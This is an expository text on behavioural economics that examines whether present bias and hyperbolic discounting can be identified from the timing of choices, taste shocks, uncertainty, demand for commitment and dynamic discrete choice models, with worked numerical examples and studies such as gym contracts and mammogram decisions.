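Someone who leaves a tax return until the last week may be procrastinating because of present bias, or may have been waiting for a free afternoon. Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, asked whether an observer who knows only when people finish a task could tell these explanations apart.

In their model, a person has to complete a task once before a deadline or pay a penalty. Each day she draws a payoff for doing it that day, which may be a cost or a benefit. The draws are independent and come from the same distribution, which she knows, but she doesn't know her future draws. She completes the task if today's payoff is higher than the value she places on waiting. The observer knows the completion rate for each day, meaning the probability that she completes the task then if she hasn't already done so.

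Take a task with two days left and a penalty of 10 on the third day, and set δ to 1. A consistent person faces a daily cost of 2 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/4, and 12 with probability 1/2. On the second day she does the task if it costs 2 or 8, since both are less than the penalty. On the first day, waiting has an expected cost of

1/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 8 + 1/2 × 10 = 7.5,

so she does the task only if it costs 2. Her completion rates are 25% on the first day and 50% on the second.

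Now suppose a sophisticated person with β = 0.5 finds the task half as unpleasant, with costs of 1, 4 and 6. On the second day, the penalty feels like 5, so she does the task if it costs 1 or 4. On the first day, the expected cost of waiting is 6.25, which feels like 3.125, so she does it only if it costs 1. Her completion rates are also 25% and 50%. A naive person with the same β and costs has these rates too. She wrongly expects to do the task on the second day even at a cost of 6, which makes waiting seem less unpleasant, but she still does it on the first day if it costs 1. An observer who saw the completion dates of thousands of people like these could not tell the three types apart.

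Heidhues and Strack prove that this is always possible. They first show that, whatever β and δ are, the completion rate never falls as the deadline approaches. With fewer days left, there are fewer chances of an easy one, so waiting is worth less. They then prove the converse, that any sequence of completion rates that never falls can be produced with any β and δ and any penalty. For each such combination, there is a payoff distribution, the same every day, that makes a sophisticated person produce exactly those rates, and another that does so for a fully naive person. Heffetz, O'Donoghue and Schneider (2023) explain in *A Note on the Identification of Present Bias and Forgetting* why any β and δ can fit. Each time the completion rate rises, the person has begun to accept costs that she refused on every earlier day. Her earlier behaviour doesn't restrict how often those costs occur, so their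 frequency can be chosen to match the rise.

A rush before the deadline is therefore not a sign of present bias. In an example by Heidhues and Strack, two people have thirty days to pay a parking fine. One is time-consistent and the other is present-biased but sophisticated, with β = 0.8. They draw their costs from slightly different distributions of the same family. Both have a completion rate of just over 73% on the last day, and their rates differ by less than half a percentage point on every day.

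Researchers usually get around the problem by assuming a particular shape for the distribution of payoffs, but that assumption can determine the answer. Heidhues and Strack simulated a time-consistent person (β = 1) with five days to complete a task and payoffs drawn evenly from a fixed range. They gave a hypothetical analyst the exact completion rates, the true δ, and the correct mean and variance of the payoffs. The analyst's best estimate of β is 0.82 assuming a normal distribution, 0.76 assuming a logistic distribution, about 0.63 assuming a Laplace distribution, and about 0.57 assuming an extreme value distribution, which is common in applied work. Most of the wrong distributions fit almost perfectly, so the analyst would have little reason to suspect a mistake.

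### More deadlines, or more than the completion date

A task with several deadlines might reveal more. New York City parking tickets, for instance, become more expensive in steps. Completion rates rise before each deadline and drop right after it, so Heidhues and Strack's proof doesn't directly apply. The same costs have to explain the person's behaviour in several rounds.

Heffetz and colleagues tested this with numerical examples. In one, deadlines fall on days 20, 40 and 60, each with a penalty of 20, and a consistent person's daily costs are spread evenly up to about 1,500, with a 1% chance of no cost at all. A person with β = 0.8 and the same costs is less likely to complete the task on each day. But if her highest cost is lowered to about 1,100, her completion rates become almost identical to the consistent person's. In principle, enough data would reveal the difference, but they conclude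 that it is too small to use in practice. They also made identification easier than it would be in reality by assuming that they knew the general shape of the cost distribution.

They also considered forgetting, since a person may leave a ticket unpaid because she forgot about it. Forgetting can produce patterns of completion that varying costs can't, so it may be easier to detect than present bias, but they doubt that real data would be varied enough to detect it.

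Bisin and Hyndman (2014), in *Present-Bias, Procrastination and Deadlines in a Field Experiment*, gave students tasks with a deadline and estimated present bias from their failed attempts as well as their completion rates. A failed attempt shows that a student was willing to start that day, which a completion date alone would not show. They concluded that over 40% of the students were present-biased, but to get numerical estimates of the bias, they still had to fit a simplified model of when students choose to work.

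Price data help here too. Heidhues and Strack suppose that an observer also learns each day how much a person would pay to be rid of the task at once, for example by having someone else file her taxes. As the number of remaining days shrinks, waiting should lose its value quickly if she delays because she hopes for an easy day, and more slowly if she delays because she is impatient. In their example, the observer still learns almost nothing about β from five days of such prices, but can narrow β to a small range with twenty days, provided that the observer already knows δ.

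### How plausible are the shocks?

These theorems show only that taste shocks could explain the reversals. One way to test whether they do is to see if the same people revise their plans in the same way twice. If everyone had a fixed β and there were no taste shocks, a person who postponed work once would do so again by a similar amount.

A person's reversals on one occasion are a poor predictor of their reversals on another. In *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice* (2019), Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger let people revise their food orders on two occasions. According to Strack and Taubinsky, a person's tendency to switch to less healthy food on the first occasion had a correlation of only 0.2 to 0.33 with their tendency to do so on the second. Strack and Taubinsky also reanalysed the work experiment by Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, in which 80 people divided tasks in two separate three-week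 blocks. The correlation between a person's estimated β in the first block and in the second was −0.08, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.29 to 0.15. Careless answers don't explain this, because people's revised allocations correlated strongly with their original ones (0.76 and 0.83).

Strack and Taubinsky square these correlations and conclude that stable differences in time preference explain 4% to 11% of the variation in the food revisions and at most about 2% in the work experiment. Squaring makes these shares too small, because if each measurement is the sum of a lasting trait and an independent shock, the correlation between two measurements is already the share of the variation that comes from the trait. Under that assumption, stable differences explain 20% to 33% of the variation in the food experiment and up to 15% in the work experiment. Most of the variation in both experiments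 still comes from something that changes between occasions.

But low correlations don't show that present bias is weak, meaning that β is close to 1. If everyone had a β of 0.8, taste shocks would cause all the differences between people and the correlation would be zero, but the average person would still put off work. Low correlations do show that shocks are large enough to make the usual estimates of β unreliable.

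The direction of the reversals is better evidence for present bias. In the email experiment by Read and colleagues, people switched about equally in both directions, as we would expect if random shocks were responsible. With food, films and unpleasant work, people mostly switch towards whatever is more gratifying at the time. Taste shocks alone could explain this only if, in each case, people wanted the more virtuous option only some of the time, but strongly enough then to justify planning for it. A β below 1 predicts the direction in every case. Strack and Taubinsky themselves think the shared direction is unlikely to be a coincidence, and they recommend updating our beliefs cautiously on these experiments, as we would on any other correlation. Some economists look instead at whether people will pay to restrict their later choices, since a consistent person who expects taste shocks would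 rather keep both snacks available.

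## Can uncertainty look like hyperbolic discounting, and does demand for commitment tell them apart?

Taste shocks can explain why time-consistent people change their plans, and other kinds of uncertainty can explain why the weight people put on future rewards seems to fall steeply at first and slowly later. Someone who doubts that a promised reward will arrive, or who pictures distant rewards only vaguely, may choose as a hyperbolic discounter would. Unlike someone who foresees her own present bias, this person has no reason to restrict her later choices. Economists have therefore often used demand for commitment to tell the two apart, but people also commit for reasons unrelated to present bias.

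### Promises of unknown reliability

A promised reward may never arrive, for example because the debtor defaults or the shop closes. The hazard rate λ is the chance per unit of time that this happens. If the person knows λ and it never changes, the reward survives a delay of k with probability e^(−λk). Weighting rewards by this probability is exponential discounting, with δ = e^(−λ).

In 1998, the evolutionary theorist Peter Sozou considered someone who knows that the hazard rate is constant but doesn't know what it is. *Hyperbolic discounting* (2018) gives the beliefs that Sozou assumed, an exponential distribution over the possible rates:

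p(λ) = (1/c)e^(−λ/c)

The average rate is c, and lower rates are more likely than higher ones. To find the chance that the reward survives a delay of k, the person averages e^(−λk) over all the rates from zero upwards:

∫ (1/c)e^(−λ/c) × e^(−λk) dλ = (1/c)/(1/c + k) = 1/(1 + ck)

This is the hyperbolic discount function, which is steep at first because unreliable promises mostly fail early, and flat later because the promises that last are mostly reliable. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* points out that this explanation leaves no role for a dislike of waiting.

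If the promise still stands after t days, this person learns that high hazard rates are less likely than she first believed. A hyperbolic discounter with a fixed c doesn't make this update. Bayes' rule multiplies her original beliefs about the hazard rate λ by e^(−λt), which gives another exponential distribution with the lower average c/(1 + ct). With c = 1, she initially prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, as a hyperbolic discounter would. After 30 days her average hazard rate has fallen from 1 to 1/31, so the $110, now a day away, is worth 110 × 31/32, or about $106.60, and she still waits.

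In general, her weight on a reward due on day d, judged on day t, is (1 + ct)/(1 + cd). The numerator doesn't depend on d, so her weights on any two evaluation days are proportional, which is the condition for time consistency. Drouhin's consistent hyperbolic discounter, whose c shrinks over time, has these weights when c starts at 1.

Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, proves that this holds for any pattern of hazard. If a reward has survived until day t, its chance of surviving until day d is the original chance for day d divided by the original chance for day t. The divisor is the same for all later dates, so the person's ranking of later rewards doesn't change. If she also has a time preference separate from the hazard, it must be exponential for the ranking to stay the same.

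In Halevy's simplest example, some promises are always kept and the rest never are. Suppose one in ten is never kept and the person has no other reason to discount. She prefers $100 now to a promised $105, which is worth $94.50 to her. If both payments are weeks away, they carry the same risk, so she prefers the $105. Her weights are 1 now and 0.9 at every delay, which is quasi-hyperbolic discounting with β = 0.9 and δ = 1. But if she is offered the $100 when it falls due, she knows this promise is reliable, so she waits for the $105 as planned.

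The explanation is more convincing for doubtful promises than for the risk of death, which rises with age after childhood. Halevy shows that the perceived risk can still fall, because people who survive learn that they are less frail than they feared. With an exponential prior, this happens only if the expected risk at the start exceeds the rate at which ageing increases it. If ageing raises a person's risk of death by 9% a year, she would have to start out expecting an annual risk above 9%, far more than most young adults face.

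Unknown hazard rates therefore can't explain why people change their minds. In Halevy's later three-question experiment, someone who discounts for an unknown hazard rate would violate stationarity but not time consistency. Few of the students showed this pattern.

Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, make a similar objection using O'Donoghue and Rabin's unpleasant task, which people schedule for April 1 and then postpone to April 15. They say Sozou's model predicts the opposite, since a task that hasn't gone away by late March probably has a low hazard rate, so the person should become more patient. But in February she already took into account that her choice would matter only if the task survived until April 1. Her ranking of the two dates therefore stays the same, by Halevy's algebra.

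### Waiting for berries to ripen

Dasgupta and Maskin can explain a change of mind by assuming that the timing of a reward is uncertain. They describe a blackbird that can watch either a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush. The blackberries are worth more but usually ripen later, and crows may eat the fruit of either bush at any time.

Suppose the raspberries are worth 100 and usually ripen on day 4, while the blackberries are worth 120 and usually ripen on day 8. Measured from the start, each bush has a 10% chance of ripening on each day before its usual date, and the hazard rate for crows is 0.1 a day. At first, the raspberries have an expected value of about 73 and the blackberries about 77, so the bird watches the blackberries. If neither bush has ripened by day 4, the raspberries are about to ripen and are worth 100, while the blackberries are worth about 93, so the bird switches to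 the raspberries.

The chance of early ripening mattered more for the blackberries. At the start, the expected wait was 3.2 days for the raspberries and 4.8 for the blackberries, a difference of 1.6 days. On day 4 the difference is about 2.7 days. The bird has learned that the blackberries didn't ripen early, and it would have switched at the start too if it had known this. An observer who thought the ripening dates were certain would see a preference reversal.

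According to Dasgupta and Maskin, evolution may have given animals and people urges that suit situations where the dates of rewards are uncertain. The same urges mislead them when the dates are certain. In experiments, pigeons have learned to commit themselves to waiting for the larger reward. So even if uncertainty explains where an urge came from, an animal or person with that urge may still want commitment.

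### Patient people with blurry forecasts

*Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2017) models people who know that a reward will arrive but not how good it will be. Suppose a person who doesn't discount is considering a trip to Philadelphia. She knows from experience that the values of such trips have mean μ and variance v. She also imagines this particular trip, which gives her an estimate of its value. The estimate is right on average, but its error has variance n if the trip is one period away, 2n if it is two periods away, and so on.

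Her best estimate combines the two sources:

μ + D(k) × (imagined value − μ), where D(k) = v/(v + nk)

Dividing the top and bottom by v gives D(k) = 1/(1 + ck), with c = n/v. The further away the trip is, the less she trusts her imagination and the closer her estimate stays to the average. If μ is zero, her estimate of a reward is on average its true value times 1/(1 + ck), as if she discounted hyperbolically.

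Gabaix and Laibson prove that a "confused social scientist", who knew the true values of the rewards and assumed that people did too, would estimate exactly this discount function from their choices. The forecasters also reverse their preferences. With μ = 0 and c = 1, a reward of 110 tomorrow seems worth 55 today on average, so most forecasters would take 100 today. If the 100 is 30 days away and the 110 is 31 days away, a small majority would choose the 110.

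Unlike the person who doubts a promise, these people lose something by choosing the immediate reward, and they would wait if they could see the later one clearly. In another of Gabaix and Laibson's examples, a driver loses 2 by avoiding a pothole and 4 by hitting it. Most potholes are small and hard to see from a distance, so she estimates the damage at only 1.3 on average and drives on. Her choice doesn't show that she cares little about what happens in a few seconds.

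If μ is not zero, they can make choices that no real discounter would make. Suppose μ = 1 and c = 0.1, and a party's true value to a person is −1. She declines on the day. Ten periods ahead, her estimate of the party's value averages zero, and twenty periods ahead it averages about 0.33, so she tends to accept. Positive discount weights can shrink the party's negative value but can't make it positive.

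Gabaix and Laibson also predict that people will be more patient when they can forecast better. In one experiment, people divided a task between now and later, and those who had to spend an hour thinking about it first chose more patiently. Monkeys seem to discount rewards by 10% a second in an abstract computer task, but by very little when the same choice looks like foraging, which is hard to explain with a single fixed discount function. The result with people is less decisive, because an hour's wait might also weaken a temptation.

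### Averages of exponential discounters

The integral that gave Sozou's result can also describe a population in which each person discounts exponentially at their own rate. If λ is a person's discount rate and p(λ) is the share of people with that rate, the average weight in the population is again 1/(1 + ck), which is hyperbolic. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* notes more generally that weighted averages of exponential curves come close to a hyperbola.

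Two people are enough to produce the effect. Suppose Ann has a discount factor of 0.9 and Ben has one of 0.5. An experimenter asks each of them what immediate sum would be as good as $100 received after various delays, and averages their answers for each delay.

| Delay | Ann | Ben | Average | Hyperbola with c = 0.43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| 1 | $90 | $50 | $70 | $70 |
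| 2 | $81 | $25 | $53 | $54 |
| 3 | $73 | $13 | $43 | $44 |
| 5 | $59 | $3 | $31 | $32 |
| 10 | $35 | $0 | $17 | $19 |

The average falls by 30% in the first period but by only about 10% between delays 10 and 11, because Ben's answers soon contribute almost nothing. If the experimenter repeats the questions a month later, Ann and Ben give the same answers. The average then looks like one person's fixed hyperbolic discount function. That person would be expected to change her mind, though neither Ann nor Ben ever does.

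Averaging doesn't affect every kind of data this way. If the experimenter asks Ann and Ben to choose between $100 and $135 one period later, Ann always waits and Ben never does, however far off the payments are, so the share who choose the later payment is always half. Differences between exponential discounters therefore can't explain why, in the email experiment by Read and colleagues, more people chose the sooner payment when it was immediate.

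However, if Ann and Ben decide as a group by adding up their discounted rewards, with equal influence in every period, they will actually abandon some of their joint plans, as the planner did when acting for two people with different discount factors.

Millner and Heal showed that the group can keep its plans if it gives up time invariance and lets each person's influence shrink every period by that person's own discount factor. The drawback is that Ann has over 99% of the influence after ten periods.

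Millner and Heal point out that the same decisions can be described another way. Ann and Ben could keep equal influence but count each person's whole life from the start, including past enjoyment. Ben has already had most of his discounted enjoyment, so little of it depends on what happens next. We can't tell from the group's choices which description is right.

This affects how researchers interpret household data. In a 2014 study, Abi Adams and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that households behave like a single consistent person with unchanging preferences, and traced household inconsistency to differences in discounting. But they also found considerable support for a model in which each member's influence changes in the way just described, and Millner and Heal note that such households are time-consistent.

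They think equal influence in every period is a more realistic assumption when the group's members are replaced, as when each generation decides how much of a country's oil to extract. Earlier generations then have no say, so the plan may really change.

Governments face a similar problem when they are unsure which discount rate to use. Martin Weitzman averaged over possible rates to argue for lower rates on more distant public projects. Halevy notes that this averaging leads to inconsistent choices. A government that reaches 2040 doesn't learn from getting there which discount rate was right, whereas a person whose promised reward is still available learns that high hazard rates are unlikely.

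### What demand for commitment should show

The sophisticated gym-goer would give up as much as 1 unit of value for a contract that made her exercise. Someone who doubts that a promise will be kept would give up nothing for such a contract, because she expects to agree with her later choice. Gabaix and Laibson's forecasters would also give up nothing, because they expect to know more later. People who expect taste shocks have a reason to keep their options open.

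If someone pays to remove an option, that seems to be good evidence that she expects to disagree with her later self. But not paying doesn't show that her preferences are consistent, because a naive present-biased person expects to carry out her plan and so doesn't ask for commitment. Gabaix and Laibson observe that their patient forecasters behave just like naive hyperbolic discounters, reversing their choices but never paying to prevent it.

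A sophisticated person may refuse commitment too if she is uncertain about the future. *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019) analyses this case. Suppose a gym visit brings $8 of later health benefits, and its immediate cost varies from day to day, with any amount from $0 to $10 equally likely. In advance, the person wants to go whenever the cost is below $8. If β = 0.8, she knows she will go only when it is below $6.40.

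A binding contract would make her go every day. On the 16% of days when the cost is between $6.40 and $8, the contract gains her 80 cents on average. On the 20% of days when the cost is above $8, it loses her $1 on average. Averaged over all days, it gains her 12.8 cents and loses her 20 cents, so she refuses it. With β = 0.7 she would sign, because the contract would help on 24% of days and the gain averaged over all days would be 28.8 cents. Mild present bias and a moderate chance of bad days are enough to eliminate demand for commitment, even in someone who understands herself perfectly.

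### How many people commit

By this reasoning, few people should commit, but many do. Carrera and colleagues collected 33 studies that offered people commitment contracts. Some contracts penalized people for missing a goal, while others removed an option, such as withdrawing money from a savings account. The table gives the average share of people who accepted.

| What was at stake | Penalty contracts | Contracts that removed options |
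|---|---|---|
| The person's own money | 22% | 42% |
| Money or goods from the experimenter | 47% | 63% |
| Something else | 42% | 43% |
| All studies | 37% | 45% |

Demand for commitment varies widely around these averages. Only 11% of people offered a contract to quit smoking put their own money at stake, while 28% accepted a restricted savings account in the Philippines. When Frank Schilbach offered people in India a choice between money for certain and the same amount only if they stayed sober, between 31% and 55% chose the conditional payment. In Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger's study of tedious work, 59% chose to restrict their later choices, but substantially fewer did so when they had to pay a small price.

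The price matters because a person may lose nothing by accepting a free restriction, for instance if they would never have used the option anyway. Gabaix and Laibson see the scarcity of commitment products in real markets as a point in favour of their model, and they say that most experiments find little or no willingness to pay for commitment.

People may also want commitment for reasons other than their own inconsistency. Savers may lock money away to protect it from relatives, and other people may accept an offer of commitment because they feel pressure to agree. Measured impatience also doesn't reliably predict demand for commitment. Carrera and colleagues report that some studies found a positive correlation between the two, while others found a negative one.

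### Contracts to go to the gym more, and less

Carrera and colleagues tested how well demand for commitment reveals time inconsistency by offering gym members contracts to visit more and contracts to visit less. The 1,248 participants belonged to a gym in a city in the American Midwest. Most of them chose between $80 for certain and $80 only if they made at least 8, 12 or 16 visits in the next four weeks. They also chose between $80 for certain and $80 only if they made fewer than 8, 12 or 16 visits.

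For the contracts to exercise more, 64% accepted the goal of 8 visits, 49% the goal of 12, and 32% the goal of 16. Between 27% and 34% accepted the contracts to exercise less. People who accepted one type were more likely than others to accept the other. Almost half of those who accepted a contract for more visits also accepted the one for fewer visits at the same threshold, though nobody can want to push her later self both above and below the same number of visits. This weakens the evidence from the contracts to exercise more that many people knew they were present-biased.

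The participants had not simply misread the second offer. Those who expected to go often were more likely to accept the "more" contracts and less likely to accept the "fewer" contracts. Leaving out people who failed attention or comprehension checks reduced acceptance of the "fewer" contracts only from 31% to 30%. Carrera and colleagues think some people like to accept offers and others misjudge what a contract is worth. Such errors don't cancel out in yes-or-no choices. If 5% of people want a contract and everyone has a 10% chance of choosing wrongly, 14% will accept it.

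In the experiment's test of awareness, some participants saw a graph of their past visits and learned that earlier participants had overestimated their attendance by one visit a week. They became less optimistic about their own attendance, and their demand for "more" contracts fell by 8 percentage points. This makes sense if costs are uncertain, because someone who recognises her present bias expects to miss the goal more often and lose the money. A fall in demand for commitment may therefore be a sign of greater sophistication.

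Carrera and colleagues got better results by asking how much people would pay for a reward per visit. Someone who expects to go to the gym 13 times should value an extra dollar per visit at about $13 if she is time-consistent. If she would pay more, she values the dollar's effect on her own behaviour. On average, participants expected 12.9 visits when they earned $1 per visit, but would have paid $18.30 for that reward. Part of the difference may reflect a liking for any incentive, so the researchers also made a more cautious estimate that ignored the first dollar. By that estimate, participants would pay about $1.78 for each extra visit they could get their later selves to make.

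This measure rose when people learned they had been too optimistic, as it should if it reflects awareness of present bias. It also averaged close to zero among people who expected the reward not to change their attendance. People can name a price above or below their expected earnings, so errors in the two directions can cancel in the average. From these prices, together with forecast and actual attendance, Carrera and colleagues estimated an average β of 0.55, while participants believed on average that theirs was 0.84.

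People who are only partly aware of their bias can make commitments that are too weak. Suppose the quasi-hyperbolic gym-goer with β = 0.5 believes that her β at the gym will be 0.52. She predicts that exercising will be worth −16 + 15.6 = −0.4, so she signs a contract with a penalty of 0.5 for leaving. At the gym, exercising is actually worth −1, so she leaves and pays the penalty.

Something like this may have happened in Anett John's *When Commitment Fails*, in which people with low incomes chose their own savings plan and the penalty for abandoning it. Bank savings rose considerably on average, but 55% of the clients defaulted and lost money, possibly because they chose penalties that were too low.

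### Commitment against a change of values

Even reliable evidence of demand for commitment wouldn't show that discounting was responsible. The gym-goer who does not discount, but values the exercise at −16 beforehand and at −31 at the gym, would also want a contract if she foresaw this change. Without one, she would go home at once and get 0, because she would know that she would walk out of the gym. With a penalty of 2 for leaving, she would exercise, and she values that outcome at 13 in advance, so she would give up as much as 13 for the contract.

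Institutions may also seek commitment because they expect their values to change. A transport minister who expects her successor to prefer parks can sign a binding contract for a road, even though the ministry always uses the same exponential discount rate. But not everyone who foresees a change of values will resist it. A minister who trusts her successor's judgement might leave the decision open.

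In general, no choice of contract could distinguish the two explanations, because rewriting a discount function as a changing reward doesn't change the value of any plan, including plans with penalties and locked accounts.

The kind of option that people want to remove can still be informative. Gym visits, saving and sobriety all involve costs and benefits on different dates, so either explanation could account for a wish to commit to them. But suppose someone pays on Monday to make coffee unavailable on Friday, leaving only tea, and neither drink has after-effects. If her rewards were fixed and she discounted them all with the same function, she would have no reason to do this, because her ranking of two drinks on the same afternoon would never reverse. She must expect her tastes to change, or expect her desire for one drink to grow faster than her desire for the other as Friday approaches.

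## Can the reward and the discount function both be recovered from choices?

The naive gym-goer, who buys a membership and then goes home, has a reward of −1 for buying, −16 for exercising and 30 for the benefits. An observer who sees only her choices and assumes she discounts exponentially can explain them perfectly with a reward of +1 for owning a membership and a benefit of only 10 from exercise. Joining and going home is then worth 1, going home at once is worth 0, and once she is at the gym, exercising is worth at most −16 + 10 = −6. These rewards fit her choices for every δ up to 1, so they don't reveal δ either. If δ is 0.5, the observer has to change only the reward for buying, because exercising is worth −16 + 0.5 × 30 = −1 even with the original benefit.

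The sophisticated gym-goer has the same rewards but never buys, because she foresees that she would walk out. To the same observer she looks like someone who doesn't value fitness. If the benefits were worth only 10 to her, she would stay at home whatever her δ.

Someone who acted on these inferences would give the first woman another membership and stop suggesting exercise to the second. Yet before they get to the gym, both women think the benefits justify the effort.

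In these examples the observer learns only which option each woman prefers. When people's choices vary from day to day, the observer also learns how often they choose each option, and therefore how strongly they prefer it. This extra detail still doesn't reveal the discount function.

### Why every β and δ can fit

John Rust showed in 1994 that choices generally don't identify the discount factor in standard dynamic discrete choice models. Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar extended the result in 2002. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove a version of it for people who are present-biased and sophisticated.

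In their model, a person chooses among a few actions in each of several periods. The reward for an action has two parts: one that depends on the person's situation and the period, and a random taste shock. The observer knows the distribution of the shocks, how often the person chooses each action in each situation, and how each action affects the chances of each situation coming next. The person also knows these chances. The observer sets the reward for one action, such as resting, to 0.

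Even with all this information, the observer can pick any β and δ, and a unique set of rewards will then reproduce the choice probabilities exactly. Since β can be 1, an exponential discounter with suitable rewards can match the choice probabilities of any present-biased person.

The proof uses log odds. If a student works with probability p and rests otherwise, her log odds of working are ln(p/(1 − p)). They are 0 if she works half the time and positive if she works more often. If taste shocks follow an extreme value distribution, as is usually assumed, the log odds equal the value to her of working minus the value of resting, excluding the shocks.

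The observer starts with the last period and moves backwards. In the last period the student has no future to consider, so her log odds of working equal the reward for working. The observer can then use these rewards to calculate how much the last period is worth to her, on average, in each situation she might be in.

In the period before that, working also affects what comes next, so

log odds of working = reward for working + βδ × future gain,

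where the future gain is the amount by which working now improves the last period. The observer already knows the log odds and the future gain. Whatever value they choose for βδ, they can subtract the second term and find a reward that fits.

The observer then calculates what this period is worth and moves back another step. From here on, they must also account for the student knowing that her later selves will be present-biased. They have already found the later rewards, so they can predict what those selves will do. Each observed log odds adds one unknown reward, so the observer can always find a reward that fits it. The same steps work for a naive student, except that the observer predicts her later choices using the β she expects to have.

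Suppose the student works half the time, and working raises the value of the next period by 10. Her log odds of working are 0, so working must reduce her current reward by βδ × 10. That reduction is 9 if βδ = 0.9 and 5 if βδ = 0.5.

These explanations differ in what the student would plan in advance. If β = 1 and δ = 0.9, she is time-consistent and would plan to work half the time, as she does. If β = 0.5 and δ = 1, she would compare a cost of 5 with a gain of 10 when planning, so her log odds of working would be 5 and she would plan to work on 99% of days. She would then be working about half as often as she would like to, and a tutor who set her deadlines might help her.

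This proof lets rewards differ from period to period, but the result does not depend on that. Abbring and colleagues also prove it for a person with an infinite horizon whose rewards never change. Rawat and Rust explain the underlying problem by counting. With 120 situations and 5 actions, for example, the choice probabilities provide 120 × 4 = 480 independent numbers. If the observer fixes the reward for one action in each situation, 480 unknown rewards remain. Estimating those takes all 480 numbers, which leaves none for estimating the discount factor.

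The problem also affects inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the standard econometric model and a common IRL model give the same choice probabilities for exponential discounters. In the econometric model, choices vary because of taste shocks, while in the IRL model they vary because the agent gets a bonus for varying its actions. Kang also shows that even an observer who knows the discount factor δ has to assume the reward for one action in each situation before inferring the other rewards from choices.

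### Changing the future but not the present

To recover the discount factor, the observer has to know or assume something about the rewards. Few decisions have obvious rewards, but the rules of a game occasionally supply them. Rawat and Rust mention a study of professional tennis that sets the reward at 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it, and can therefore use players' serves to infer their beliefs.

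Magnac and Thesmar proposed a more widely used approach, which is to find something that changes a person's future but not the reward for acting today. The assumption that today's reward stays the same is called an exclusion restriction.

Suppose a second student dislikes working as much as the first, but working improves her next period by only 8. If βδ = 0.5, the cost of working is 5 and her log odds are −5 + 4 = −1, so she works 27% of the time. If βδ = 0.9, the cost is 9 and her log odds are −9 + 7.2 = −1.8, so she works 14% of the time. We can therefore infer βδ from how often she works, and then the cost from βδ.

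To do this, the observer has to assume that both students mind working equally, which can't be tested with these choices. If βδ = 0.5 but the second student minds working slightly more than the first, with a disutility of 5.8, she also works 14% of the time. The observer would then wrongly conclude that βδ is 0.9 and that working has a disutility of 9 for both students.

Abbring and colleagues apply the method to margarine purchases. Today's prices for rival brands shouldn't affect how much a shopper enjoys a particular brand, but they help predict future prices, so they matter to a shopper deciding which brand to get used to. An earlier study by Daljord and two co-authors used this idea and, assuming exponential discounting, estimated a weekly δ of 0.41.

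A δ of 0.41 a week would give a reward ten weeks away a weight of about 0.0001. Shoppers surely care more than that about their lives ten weeks from now. More likely, most of them don't think about future margarine prices at all. The model doesn't allow for inattention, so a failure to respond to the future shows up in its estimates as impatience.

### Separating β from δ

Separating β from δ requires observing at least three periods. With two, the person discounts only in the first, where she weights the second by βδ, so her choices depend only on the product. With three, her first-period choices weight the second period by βδ and the third by βδ². Dividing the third period's weight by the second's gives δ.

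For example, suppose adding 2 to a reward one period away raises the log odds of working by 1, and adding 2 to a reward two periods away raises them by 0.9. Then βδ = 0.5 and βδ² = 0.45, so δ = 0.9 and β = 0.56. The calculation is harder if the person makes another choice before the reward arrives, because she also has to anticipate her own present bias.

Each exclusion restriction generally gives an equation in powers of β and δ. Abbring and colleagues prove that two restrictions usually narrow the possibilities to a finite number of (β, δ) pairs, each with its own set of rewards. In a ten-period problem, two restrictions on first-period choices could still leave as many as 81 pairs.

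The second restriction also provides a test for present bias. The observer can set β to 1, use the first restriction to find δ, and calculate the rewards. If the second restriction then fails, Abbring and colleagues interpret the failure as a preference reversal, which a β below 1 can explain. But the second restriction may also fail because a factor assumed to affect only the future also affects today's reward.

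Even when the restrictions are correct, small errors in the data have a large effect on the estimate of β. In the example above, suppose the observer measures the two changes in log odds as 1.05 and 0.85 instead of 1 and 0.9. The estimated β rises from 0.56 to 0.65. If the observer measures both as 0.95, it falls to 0.48. The estimated product βδ stays between 0.475 and 0.525.

Abbring and colleagues found the same problem in a simulation with three periods, six situations and a million people who had β = 0.8 and δ = 0.5. Given the exact choice probabilities, their method recovered both values. They then simulated the people's choices 100 times and estimated β and δ from each set of data. The product βδ stayed close to 0.4, but the individual estimates varied widely. When they fitted an exponential model instead, they got δ = 0.40. An observer using that model would have correctly estimated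 how much people cared about the next period, but underestimated their patience about later periods.

Abbring and colleagues suggest looking for preference reversals more directly, for instance by studying whether people are willing to restrict their later choices. As the gym contracts showed, that evidence also has problems.

### The dispute over mammograms

Many estimates of present bias from everyday behaviour rely on an assumed formula for the reward with only a few unknown parameters, which leaves some of the data for estimating β and δ. Hanming Fang and Dan Silverman, for example, estimated β at 0.34 and δ at 0.88 a year for single mothers choosing between work and welfare. But the assumed formula can affect the estimates, as it did when analysts assumed different distributions for the cost of completing a task. In a study of job search, Daniele Paserman found that the estimates depended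 on the assumed distribution of wage offers.

Fang and Wang (2010), in *Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, tried to use exclusion restrictions instead. They studied 7,021 American women aged 51 to 64, who answered survey questions every two years, to learn why about a quarter of them did not get mammograms. In the model, a mammogram has an immediate downside, which Fang and Wang think is mostly psychological and physical, and it reduces the risk of death or poor health two years later.

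One of their exclusion restrictions used the longevity of the women's mothers. Women whose mothers were alive or had died after the age of 70 were less likely to die themselves, but Fang and Wang assumed that a mother's longevity did not affect how unpleasant her daughter would find a mammogram. They made the same assumption about the mother's education and about the woman's own age, race, marital status, education and insurance.

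Fang and Wang estimated that β and δ were both about 0.72, using two-year periods. They also estimated that women expected their future β to be 0.9999, so women seemed almost completely unaware of their present bias. In the model, 76.1% of women got mammograms. This share would rise to 78.0% if women were aware of their bias, and to 82.0% if they had no bias. When Fang and Wang used information about fathers instead of mothers, their estimates of β and δ were both between 0.75 and 0.80.

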